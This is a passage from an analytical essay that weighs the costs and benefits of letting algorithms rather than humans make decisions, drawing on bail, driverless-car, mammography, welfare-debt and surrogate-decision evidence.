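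The same algorithm is therefore worth about $2 million a year if the city uses it to reduce crime and perhaps $30 million if used to reduce jailing. The second figure is larger because reducing jailing involves more people and because the study prices a detention at more than three times an offense.

The $30,000 price of detention can be challenged as too high or too low. It counts government benefits, which are a gain to the person who receives them but a cost to taxpayers, so including them exaggerates the gain to society. It also leaves out what the city spends on running the jail and the value of freedom itself.

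### Injuries from human and driverless cars

Driving allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can count injuries instead of inferring them from errors. A law that requires a human driver in every car reserves driving decisions for humans, and the harm it does is the number of additional people hurt.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its crash record alongside an estimate for human drivers in the same places. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. The last column of the table below, calculated from the others, shows where the difference arose.

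| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | Injury crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 498 |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 128 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 109 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 58 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 49 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 841 |

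Waymo (2026) reports that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week and estimates that this prevents about thirteen injury crashes weekly. If so, requiring human drivers for the same miles would cause nearly 700 more injury crashes a year.

The crash rate for human drivers is harder to establish than Waymo's. People fail to report many crashes to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are missing and raises the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The number of crashes avoided would fall much more, from 841 to about 510. A welfare estimate depends on the difference between the two rates, which can be sensitive to such assumptions even when the percentage reduction changes little.

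San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 59% of the crashes avoided, because its human crash rate is so high. Waymo adjusts the human rates to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busier areas tend to have more crashes. The adjustment is sensible, but it makes the total number of crashes avoided depend on a model of where crashes happen. Waymo does not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night.

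The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not really crashes, then judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

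The agreement on injuries is reassuring, since a company has an interest in flattering comparisons. But the results differed by city. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. No other company provided its driverless mileage, so the researchers could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors.

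The results may not carry over to other roads. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and Waymo's comparison excludes freeways. None of the cities gets much snow.

The comparison group is also broader than the drivers Waymo replaces. It includes drunk or exhausted drivers and people in old cars without modern safety features. If a ban on driverless taxis would send passengers to human taxi drivers, the right comparison is with those drivers, but Waymo says no public data exist for them. A law could instead require a person to supervise the software from the driver's seat, but neither comparison gives a crash rate for that arrangement. IIHS warns that supervising partly automated cars is monotonous and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

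There are too few deaths to compare. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so 271 million miles would ordinarily involve about three. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. But it confirms serious injuries from police reports and records a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time, so it may be undercounting them.

Extrapolating to all traffic needs another correction because Waymo counts vehicles in crashes. A collision between two human drivers counts twice. Nationally, 10.5 million vehicles were in 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, or about 1.8 per crash. Multiplying Waymo's advantage per mile by all the miles Americans drive would therefore overstate the number of crashes prevented by almost 80%.

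### Errors that inflate or shrink the estimate

Some welfare estimates misread the unit of the accuracy gap before anyone puts a price on it. The loss of 0.54 in the 2024 review of 106 experiments, for example, is measured in standard deviations, so it does not mean 54% of cases or 0.54 of a life. To convert it into patients, a hospital would need to know how widely scores vary on its own task.

Other estimates assume that every correct diagnosis helps someone. Suppose software makes 1,000 more correct diagnoses than doctors. If 40% of those diagnoses change the patient's treatment, and the new treatment helps one patient in ten, 40 people benefit. Pricing all 1,000 as if each had helped a patient would overstate the gain by a factor of 25. This is a practical concern, because in the Kenyan trial an AI assistant improved diagnoses without reducing treatment failures.

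A correct diagnosis can even do harm. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms, and a woman who learns she has one may have surgery she doesn't need. This *overdiagnosis* matters for the British mammogram records, where letting software decide alone would have recalled 20 more healthy women for each additional woman with cancer. Suppose that the benefit of finding a dangerous cancer equals the harm of 30 unnecessary recalls, and that finding a harmless one does as much harm as 20. If 10% of the additional cancers are harmless, the average benefit of finding one equals 25 recalls (0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 20), which is more than the 20 it requires, so the software is the better choice. If 30% are harmless, the average benefit falls to 15 recalls, and the human arbitrators are better.

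The wrong baseline can hide a rule's welfare cost as well as exaggerate it. If a clinic has no radiologist at weekends, a rule requiring one may delay a Saturday reading until Monday. A study that compares scan-reading software with a radiologist who is already available would miss that delay. Driverless taxis should be compared with private cars per trip rather than per mile, because taxis also drive empty between passengers. That would shrink Waymo's safety advantage but probably not remove it, since its cars would have to drive more than five times as far per trip as private cars to cause as many injury crashes.

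A total also doesn't show who bears the cost. If detention is priced by lost earnings, jailing someone without a job costs almost nothing. An algorithm that shifted detention from employed to unemployed defendants would then appear to save money even if it jailed as many people. Using an algorithm can also change racial disparities. Angelova and colleagues compared white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and found that about a third of judges had smaller gaps in release rates than the algorithm. The algorithm was at least as fair as most judges by this measure, but replacing one of the fairer judges with it would make disparities worse. Some of the people who benefit from driverless cars never chose to ride in one. Waymo estimates that its cars were in 87 fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 56 fewer that injured cyclists.

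Finally, today's decisions affect how well people and algorithms decide later. Radiologists who leave most readings to software may lose skill, which matters when the software fails and they have to take over. In the hypothetical Hospital 1, letting the software decide yields five more correct diagnoses per 100 cases than giving radiologists the final say. Suppose radiologists become 10 percentage points less accurate and have to take over in 2% of cases. The gain falls only from 5 to 4.7 per 100 cases. To cancel the gain, they would have to take over in a third of cases.

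When judges release defendants whom a risk score rates as too risky to release, researchers can use the outcomes to check and improve the score. A court that always followed the score would lose this information, which has some value that the $2.1 million estimate does not include. But the court could probably get it at a lower cost by releasing a small random sample of borderline defendants.

### Which inputs change the answer most

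The table below varies one input at a time. The starting values for the X-ray figures are $10,000 per miss, $10 per reading, and a mixture of AI and radiologists that avoids the equivalent of one miss per 100 cases. With these inputs, requiring a radiologist for every image costs $10,490 per 100 cases. A negative number means that giving humans the final say works better than using the software alone.

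| Example | Input | Range tried | Cost of requiring a human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, per 100 cases | Cost of a miss | $1,000 to $100,000 | $1,490 to $100,490 |
| | Errors avoided by the mixture | 0.5 to 2 misses' worth | $5,490 to $20,490 |
| | Cost of a reading | $5 to $20 | $10,245 to $10,980 |
| Mammograms, 45,600 women | Healthy recalls as bad as one missed cancer | 10 to 40 | −840 to 1,680 recalls |
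| Bail, per year | Increase in misconduct | 1.4 to 3.4 points | $1.2 million to $2.9 million |
| | Use of the better ranking | Less crime or less jailing | $2.1 million or about $30 million |
| Driverless cars, 271 million miles | Share of human injury crashes assumed unreported | 0% to 32% | 510 to 841 injury crashes |
| | Human crash rate in San Francisco | Half the estimate to the full estimate | 565 to 841 injury crashes |

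The ranges differ in width because some inputs are much less certain than others. Hospitals know roughly what a reading costs, but a miss could plausibly cost $1,000 or $100,000, depending on the disease and on what doctors can do about it. The cost of a miss therefore changes the X-ray result most, and for mammograms it determines whether giving humans the final say does any harm. In the bail example, the choice between less crime and less jailing matters far more than the statistical uncertainty about the judges. A larger study could reduce the uncertainty around the 2.4-point estimate, but the city would still have to make that choice.

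## Whether anyone can know in advance that the algorithm is better

Every estimate so far is for an algorithm that researchers had already compared with people. A law that lets software decide would also cover products that nobody has tested this way, and products that change after testing. Premise 4, that lawmakers can know at the time that the algorithm is better, is therefore much harder to accept for software bought next year than for an algorithm in a published study.

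Wrongly assuming that the algorithm is better can reduce performance about as much as wrongly assuming that it is worse. In the 2024 review of 106 experiments, giving people the final say lowered performance by 0.54 where the algorithm was better. Where people were better, those assisted by the algorithm outperformed unaided people by 0.46, so they must have outperformed the algorithm alone by more than that.

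Lifting a rule doesn't force anyone to automate, and a careful hospital could test its software first. The argument from measured cost depends on institutions using that freedom to choose the best arrangement open to them, but some choose very badly.

### One fault repeated in every case

When people misuse their final say, they make different mistakes in different cases. Software applies the same procedure to everyone, so a single fault can affect every case until someone fixes it.

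Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year. In an ordinary year, people who can overrule the software add 2,000 errors. The software also has a 5% chance each year of developing a fault that would add 50,000 errors if it lasted all year and nobody corrected them.

| Who decides | Added errors in an ordinary year | Added errors in a year with a fault | Expected errors added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
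| Software alone | 0 | 50,000 | 2,500 |
| People who catch 90% of the fault's errors | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2,150 |
| People who catch 50% of the fault's errors | 2,000 | 25,000 | 3,150 |
| Software alone, with the fault fixed after three months | 0 | 12,500 | 625 |

A small chance of a repeated error can therefore outweigh the steady loss from overrides, but only if people catch more than about 76% of the errors the fault causes. Fixing the fault quickly helps far more, so one clerk who notices it and can get the system stopped does more good than hundreds who correct only their own files.

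Hotline workers noticed many of the corrupted child-protection scores, but they had other information about the families. Nursing students and nurses in an experiment did not reliably recognize when an AI was wrong. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes how the 450 students and a dozen nurses judged which intensive care patients were heading for an emergency. With the AI's most accurate predictions they did 53% to 67% better than without AI. With its most misleading ones they did 96% to 120% worse, although they handled some of those cases easily without AI.

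### Robodebt and MIDAS

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for welfare overpayments by comparing tax records with the income people had reported every two weeks. It divided a person's yearly pay by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight, which is accurate only for people with steady pay. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and lived on benefits. Averaging assigns $1,000 to every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden $13,000 of income while on benefits.

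In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the method was inaccurate and unlawful. The government used it from 2015 to 2019 to raise 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. A court approved another $475 million in compensation in June 2026, and The New Daily (2026) puts the government's total cost at more than $2.4 billion. Some of the people the government pursued went without food, and some took their own lives.

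The scheme's online phase, which began in 2016, had "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people, according to the commission's report (quoted in AIhub, 2023). An official with the time and authority to ask for payslips could have stopped many false debts. But BTW Media points out that the scheme also had a manual version in 2015 and involved staff more in its later years. The government still raised debts based on averaged income alone until November 2019.

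Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members struck down the use of averaging in numerous cases, yet the scheme continued. Each ruling settled only one case. If staff had been required to approve the debts, they would probably have approved most of them, because their department told them to use averages. The requirement might have helped mainly by slowing the department down.

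Michigan's MIDAS system allows a better test, because staff had some involvement in many of its fraud findings and none in the rest. The state agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) counts about 50,000 cases involving 40,000 people between October 2013 and August 2015. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that one likely reason so many of the fully automatic findings were wrong was a data-import fault that often left the system without the information it needed.

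By May 2017 the agency had rechecked 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them (47.5%). In 72% of those reversals, it had averaged a worker's wages over a whole quarter and treated the average as evidence that the person was working while claiming benefits. This was Robodebt's mistake over a shorter period, made even though staff had taken part in the decisions. The other reversals made up only 13% of the rechecked cases.

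These figures suggest that staff caught many errors caused by missing data but accepted the averaging because it was their agency's own practice. Not every reversal cleared an innocent person, however, because the agency reversed the averaging cases unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and employers often didn't. Staff may also have handled easier cases than the software did.

Giving a human the final say helps when a case looks wrong to the reviewer, but it protects people much less when the reviewer's instructions are at fault. Either government could have found the averaging fault by checking a few hundred results against payslips. Both examples are good reasons not to let untested software decide, but they are little evidence about software that has passed a fair test.

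### When a good test result misleads

Software can also pass a test that measures the wrong thing. A *proxy target* is an outcome that designers use in place of the one they care about, usually because the data are easier to get. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes a study in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues audited a program that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program used health spending as a proxy for illness. Hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program ranked Black patients too low. Using data on 49,618 patients, the researchers simulated ranking by illness instead, and the share of Black patients among those chosen for extra care rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

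The program predicted spending accurately, so a study that also scored doctors on spending would have found a loss from overrides where there was none. If a doctor gave a place to a sicker patient whose care cost less, the study would have counted this as an error. Bail research has a milder version of this problem, because new arrests depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes. The problem affects the British mammogram studies less, because they counted actual cancers.

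A doctor with the final say would have had trouble noticing the bias, which is visible only across thousands of patients. Such a weakness can persist even in a widely used algorithm. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians could ignore the alerts, but they saw them one patient at a time and had no way to judge the overall error rate.

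Even when an algorithm is tested against the right outcome, the result may not hold elsewhere. A breast-screening unit in Derby and Burton, England, calibrated an AI product on more than 23,000 of its own past cases and then ran it silently alongside its radiologists on 9,547 new ones. AuntMinnieEurope reports that the AI would have recalled 13.6% of the women. The radiologists recalled 3.2% after discussing doubtful cases, and normally flag 5% to 5.5% before discussion. The AI also missed 8 of the 91 cancers found during the study. The radiologists reviewed 1,135 cases that only the AI had flagged and recalled one woman, who turned out to be healthy.

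The comparison favored the radiologists because it counted a cancer only if they had recalled the woman. Some of the warnings they dismissed may have been right, as 80 were in the British arbitration study. But the high recall rate was still a problem, because the unit would have had to examine all those women.

Sometimes the problem is only a badly set threshold. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's software silently at two London services, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. It still ranked women by risk about as well as before, but its threshold was based on images from 2016 and the new images were from 2023. Resetting the threshold lowered the rates to 6.7% and 10%.

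A new threshold isn't always enough. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested one product on images from three makes of X-ray machine. On one of them, the software caught 77% of cancers even with a threshold set for that machine, compared with 94% for pairs of radiologists, though only 35 women imaged on it had cancer. Results can also change at a single site. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* cites a British program that cut the AI's recall rate from 48.3% to 13.0% by adjusting its threshold. An upgrade to the X-ray equipment's software then roughly tripled the rate.

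Lawmakers can therefore learn only that a particular version of an AI read mammograms better than people did, on particular machines in a particular year. That is still useful, because the advantage sometimes carries over. In Kelly and colleagues' study of past records, Google's software kept its advantage across five screening services.

Radiologists would quickly notice software that flags too many women, but software that misses cancers is harder to catch. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a small experiment in which ten British readers examined mammograms with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI had missed, they typically found 71% when working alone and 39% with the AI.

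### Why the person in charge may never find out

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan, 2023) shows that people who work with an algorithm every day may not learn whether it is better than they are. In the paper's mathematical model, someone supervises a machine through a long series of high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The supervisor learns whether the machine was right only if they decide to act. If a doctor orders a biopsy, the laboratory result will show this, but if the doctor sends the patient home, nobody finds out. The stakes are too high to experiment, so the doctor always does what seems best for the current patient.

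Suppose a doctor and a program disagree about 100 patients. The program recommends a biopsy for 50 of them, and 10 of those have cancer. The doctor recommends one for the other 50, and 5 of those have cancer. If the doctor follows their own judgment, they test only the second group. They find five cancers that the program would have missed, but never learn about the ten it would have caught. They also see 45 unnecessary biopsies that the program would have avoided, so the evidence looks mixed. The doctor would have found twice as many cancers with the same number of biopsies by following the program.

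De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a supervisor in this situation can hesitate forever, regularly overruling the machine without ever deciding to ignore it. The supervisor can also wrongly conclude that the machine is better. The model doesn't show how often either happens in real hospitals.

Requiring humans to make decisions can create the same problem for a whole institution. If judges must decide on bail, courts never learn how defendants detained against the algorithm's advice would have behaved if released. The requirement thus prevents courts from collecting some of the evidence that could justify ending it, so a lack of proof that the algorithm is better is a weak argument for keeping it. Full automation prevents institutions from collecting evidence that could justify returning decisions to humans. If software alone chose whom to biopsy, no one would record which of the other patients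 a doctor would have tested, and many of their cancers would go undetected until symptoms appeared.

Running software silently, as the Derby and Burton unit did, produces some of the missing evidence without violating a mandate that humans decide. The institution also has to follow up the cases that people dismissed, because otherwise the comparison will treat those dismissals as correct. Audits and staged permission for the software to decide can supply more evidence.

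### Loss of skill

Automation may also erode the human skill that any later comparison would measure. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen and switched it on only on certain days. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, the share was 22.4% among patients examined on days without the AI (the plausible range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points).

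With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, above 22.4% but no better than before the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of AI's advantage in earlier trials may come from doctors having become worse at working without it. If so, comparing AI with unaided people who are used to having it would exaggerate its benefit. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in those trials had been using AI.

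The Polish centers also performed almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, because a pause in national screening had freed up capacity. The study did not record how long doctors spent looking, so they may simply have been hurrying. The number of advanced adenomas they found per patient did not change.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of patients before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that could easily be chance. Less experienced doctors did no worse afterwards either. The Polish doctors were still using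 AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Doctors who are used to AI may look less carefully on days without it, then recover once they stop using it altogether.

Loss of skill is a reason to keep people practicing, but giving them the final say does not guarantee that they practice. The Polish doctors had full authority over every colonoscopy, and their detection rate without the software still fell. Regularly working without the software would do more to maintain their skill than having the right to overrule it.

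A long record of reliability is also a reason to expect less from human oversight. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) argues that people may learn less from an assistant that is always right than from one known to make mistakes, because they check the reliable one less. If that is correct, people will be least prepared for a rare fault when the software has been reliable for years. In the agency example, giving people the final say was worthwhile when they caught 90% of a fault's errors. If long reliance on good software lowered that share to 50%, the agency would do better to let the software decide alone, even if it had no faster way of finding the fault.

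## Whether evidence from prediction tasks applies to decisions about values

Algorithms that outperform people do so at specific tasks, such as finding cancers or forecasting arrests. A judge who sentences an offender makes forecasts too, but also has to decide how much punishment or mercy is right. Premise 5 is that the decisions a law reserves for the sake of agency are relevantly like the ones researchers have studied, which is far from obvious for decisions that involve values.

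The best studies examine decisions where researchers can check the outcome, people broadly agree on the aim, and there are enough similar cases to estimate error rates. Other decisions lack some of these features.

| Decision | Can anyone check the outcome? | Do people agree on the aim? | Are there many similar cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a mammogram | Yes, after follow-up | Mostly | Yes |
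| Bail | Only for people the judge released | Mostly, where the law limits judges to the risk of misconduct | Yes |
| Sentencing | Reoffending, but not whether the punishment was deserved | No | Yes, for common crimes |
| Child custody | The child's later life, but only under the arrangement the court chose | Only in vague terms, such as the child's best interests | Few, since families differ in so many ways |
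| Ending treatment for a patient who cannot speak | Survival, but rarely whether the patient would have agreed | Not entirely | Yes, for common illnesses |

A judge may want a sentence to protect the public, fit the crime and help the offender reform. A longer prison term can protect the public but keep the offender from reforming. A study that scored judges only on reoffending would therefore count some deliberately merciful sentences as mistakes.

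### Splitting the forecast from the weighing

Most value-laden decisions contain forecasts that a person could leave to an algorithm. Decision theory separates the two parts like this:

value of an option = sum, over its possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome under that option × worth of the outcome)

An algorithm can supply the probabilities while a person supplies the worths. Suppose a patient will die without a ventilator, and that with one the patient will either recover or remain permanently unconscious. Set the worth of death at 0, of recovery at 1 and of permanent unconsciousness at −*b*. If *p* is the chance of recovery, the ventilator is the better option when

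*p* / (1 − *p*) > *b*

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) cites surveys indicating that many Americans would want life-saving treatment if it had at least a 1% chance of returning them to a state they found acceptable. For someone whose threshold is exactly 1%, *b* is 1/99, so that person considers permanent unconsciousness only slightly worse than death. If a doctor puts this patient's chance of recovery at 0.5% and more accurate software puts it at 3%, the doctor's forecast implies stopping treatment and the software's implies continuing. This disagreement is about the chance of recovery rather than about values, so the evidence on prediction applies directly.

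The formula needs a forecast for each option, but many tools provide only one. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes this its first objection to *predictive optimization*, its term for using machine learning to predict a person's future and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. A single forecast of rain is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because umbrellas don't affect the weather. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and others have argued that many policy problems are of this kind, but Wang and colleagues say they have not found one.

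Their examples show why the difference matters. A student whom software rates as likely to drop out may be moving to another city, in which case extra tutoring won't help. Setting high bail because of a predicted crime can make crime more likely. One hospital algorithm rated patients with asthma as unlikely to return to the hospital, but their risk was low because doctors often put them in intensive care. A hospital that used this prediction to ration intensive care would withhold that care from patients who had been benefiting from it.

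A reoffending score therefore can't determine which sentence to impose, even for a judge who cares only about reoffending, because it doesn't estimate how each possible sentence would change the offender's behavior. But judges have to guess at the same effects, usually without feedback. The objection is a reason to collect evidence on how sentences affect behavior, but only a weak reason to prefer a judge's guess.

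### Inconsistency and irrelevant facts

Another argument for applying evidence from prediction tasks to decisions about values is that people make these decisions inconsistently. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in judgments of the same case. Researchers can measure it without knowing the right answer. If one judge would give an offender two years and another would give the same offender six, their errors add up to at least four years, whatever the right sentence is.

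That reasoning assumes that only one prison sentence is correct. If the law allows two to six years, and reasonable people weigh its aims differently, two judges who choose different sentences may both have done their jobs. Better evidence of error comes from experiments that change a fact that should make no difference, however someone weighs those aims.

*Heart Versus Head* (Rachlinski, 2015) reports several such experiments with judges. In one, which The Volokh Conspiracy describes, judges considered whether a jail could strip-search all new inmates. They were more likely to find the policy unconstitutional when the person challenging it was a female student arrested at a protest than when it was a man arrested for a violent crime. In both cases, they knew the ruling would apply to every inmate.

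In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) had American federal judges decide an appeal in a war crimes case. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether a precedent supported the lower court. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more, but it had no detectable effect. The rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

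Sympathy doesn't always have this effect. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case, and found no sign that sympathy for one side affected the result. They also found at best weak evidence that the law affected it, which means much of the variation in the judges' decisions had some other cause.

The omission from the written reasons in the war crimes case matters because people can defend almost any mistake afterward as a value judgment. An outsider can sometimes test that defense. If another way of deciding does at least as well on every aim the judge accepts, and better on one, the judge's values can't justify the difference. Angelova and colleagues ran roughly this kind of test on the bail courts and found, for example, that mercy toward young defendants could not explain why judges did worse than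 the algorithm. The test fails when the data don't record the judge's aim.

### Scores that already contain a value judgment

Someone who replaces a judge with a score still has to choose what counts as fair. Suppose a court detains everyone a score labels high risk. In two groups of 100 people each, 60% of those labeled high risk and 10% of those labeled low risk would commit a crime if released, so the label means the same thing in both groups. But the first group has more high-risk members.

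| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk people, all detained | 80 | 20 |
| Detained people who would have committed no crime | 32 | 8 |
| All people who would have committed no crime | 50 | 80 |
| Share of harmless people detained | 64% | 10% |

A harmless person in Group 1 is more than six times as likely to go to jail as one in Group 2. The court can equalize these rates only by treating people with the same risk differently depending on their group, unless it detains everyone or no one. Wang and colleagues cite theorems proving that this conflict arises whenever groups offend at different rates and predictions are imperfect. Technical improvements can't remove it unless they make predictions perfect, so someone has to decide which kind of fairness to give up.

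The arithmetic applies to human judges too. Wang and colleagues' more distinctive point is that people who decide cases keep arguing about fairness, whereas an algorithm applies one answer everywhere, as if the argument were over. If people do keep arguing, replacing them with an algorithm is a real loss. But the judges in the war crimes case did not argue in public about the defendant's appeal, and Wang and colleagues concede that writing a decision down as a formula can make discrimination easier to see.

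Language models also have values built in. Contract lawyers have long disputed whether a company should break a contract when it could make more money elsewhere and still fully compensate the other side. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which five AI systems made a total of 158,388 decisions on this question. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Both models were highly consistent, but a court that chose either one would be taking a side in the dispute.

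A deeper objection is that people sometimes discover their aims by deciding cases. In an abstract reprinted in Solum's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), the legal scholar Eric Alston and the economist William Lehr describe three kinds of case in which judges must work out the law's values. In the first, technology or social change has produced facts nobody anticipated when the law was made. In the second, everyone knows the facts, but the legal standard doesn't settle whether they meet it. The third requires weighing things that have no common measure. If they are right, nobody could have written down the weights beforehand, and forecasting can't be separated from weighing in these cases.

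Novelty is a good reason to send an unusual case to a person, but not to send every case to one. A court that sentences hundreds of similar burglars a year, for example, has had time to learn how much weight it gives a guilty plea.

Some objections to algorithms concern authority rather than accuracy. Wang and colleagues complain that governments often hand policymaking to the companies that build their decision tools. COMPAS, the risk score that Wisconsin's judges may consult, comes from a private firm. A legislature could answer this complaint by setting the tool's weights itself, in public. That still wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks a criminal sentence is legitimate only if a person imposes it.

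### What *Against Predictive Optimization* establishes

Wang and colleagues go beyond values to argue that predictive tools are illegitimate by default. They looked for seven faults in eight tools, including COMPAS, Allegheny County's child-protection score and software that ranks job applicants. The faults were these: confusing predictions with the effects of decisions, imperfect proxy targets, changed conditions, limits to how well anyone can predict human lives, unequal performance between groups, poor means of appeal, and vulnerability to gaming. They found at least partial evidence of every fault in every tool, and concluded that developers should have to show that a tool avoids these problems before anyone uses it.

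A tool that predicts well can still fail if people game it. American transplant officials once considered giving kidneys to the patients who would live longest after a transplant. The plan would have favored patients whose kidneys failed when they were young, which would have given people less reason to look after their kidneys. That weaker incentive was one of the reasons the plan was rejected.

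Much of Wang and colleagues' table relies on partial evidence, such as a study of a similar product. More importantly, they mostly test the tools against their sellers' promises of accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and seldom compare them with the officials who would otherwise decide. A parole board also has trouble predicting an impulsive crime and judges people by convictions that depend partly on where police patrol. If those faults make a tool illegitimate by default, they count against the board as well. Such comparisons can favor either side. In one experiment they cite, people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city, however, did worse than a simple score.

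Their presumption also applies to less of the evidence than it may seem to. Image-reading software mostly detects diseases that patients already have, rather than predicting their future. They would demand the most justification when a government imposes a burden on someone who can't go elsewhere, as in pretrial detention, and much less when a travel agency predicts who wants a vacation.

### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

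When a patient cannot communicate and has left no instructions, most American states have doctors turn to a *surrogate*, usually a close relative. The surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called *substituted judgment*. This standard turns a decision about values into a prediction about the patient's values. If evidence from prediction tasks applies to any decision about values, it should apply to this one.

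Surrogates are not very good at predicting what treatment a patient would want. Shalowitz and colleagues draw on a review of 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and their surrogates separately guessed the answers. The surrogates were correct in about 68% of 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than the next of kin, and several studies found that doctors did worse.

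Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a simple rule. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterward, and don't want it otherwise. In the situations where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. (Both figures are above 68% probably because these situations were easier.) The rule used no information about the patient's character, beliefs or history.

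Such percentages can obscure which patients the errors affect. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes a study in which 200 patients imagined having a stroke and chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. All but five wanted the drug. The patients' surrogates predicted 192 of the 200 choices correctly, while a rule that everyone wants the drug would have been right for 195. The surrogates identified one of the five who refused, whom the rule would have missed, but they also wrongly predicted that four others would refuse. A rule based on the majority makes fewer mistakes in total, but all of them are about people with unusual wishes.

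A better predictor would use more information. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed surveying many people about their treatment preferences and predicting a patient's preferences from traits such as age, religion and education, as *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, by Brian Earp and colleagues, later proposed, but did not test, a language model trained on the patient's own writing.

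There is now one early test of something similar, a prototype that two critics of the idea, Starke and Jox, helped build with different machine learning methods. It predicted preferences with up to 70.6% accuracy. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers describe this as at least on par with typical estimates for human surrogates. Those estimates come from other studies with other patients and questions, so comparing 70.6% with the surrogates' 68% doesn't establish that the prototype is more accurate. The stroke study shows how much such figures depend on how many people want the same thing.

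Earp and colleagues also explain why a decisive test is hard. Doctors can't ask the patient, who may die or never regain the ability to decide. The illness may have changed a patient who does recover, so even later approval isn't proof. Researchers therefore have to test predictors on healthy people's answers about imagined situations, or on people who record their wishes shortly before losing the ability to decide.

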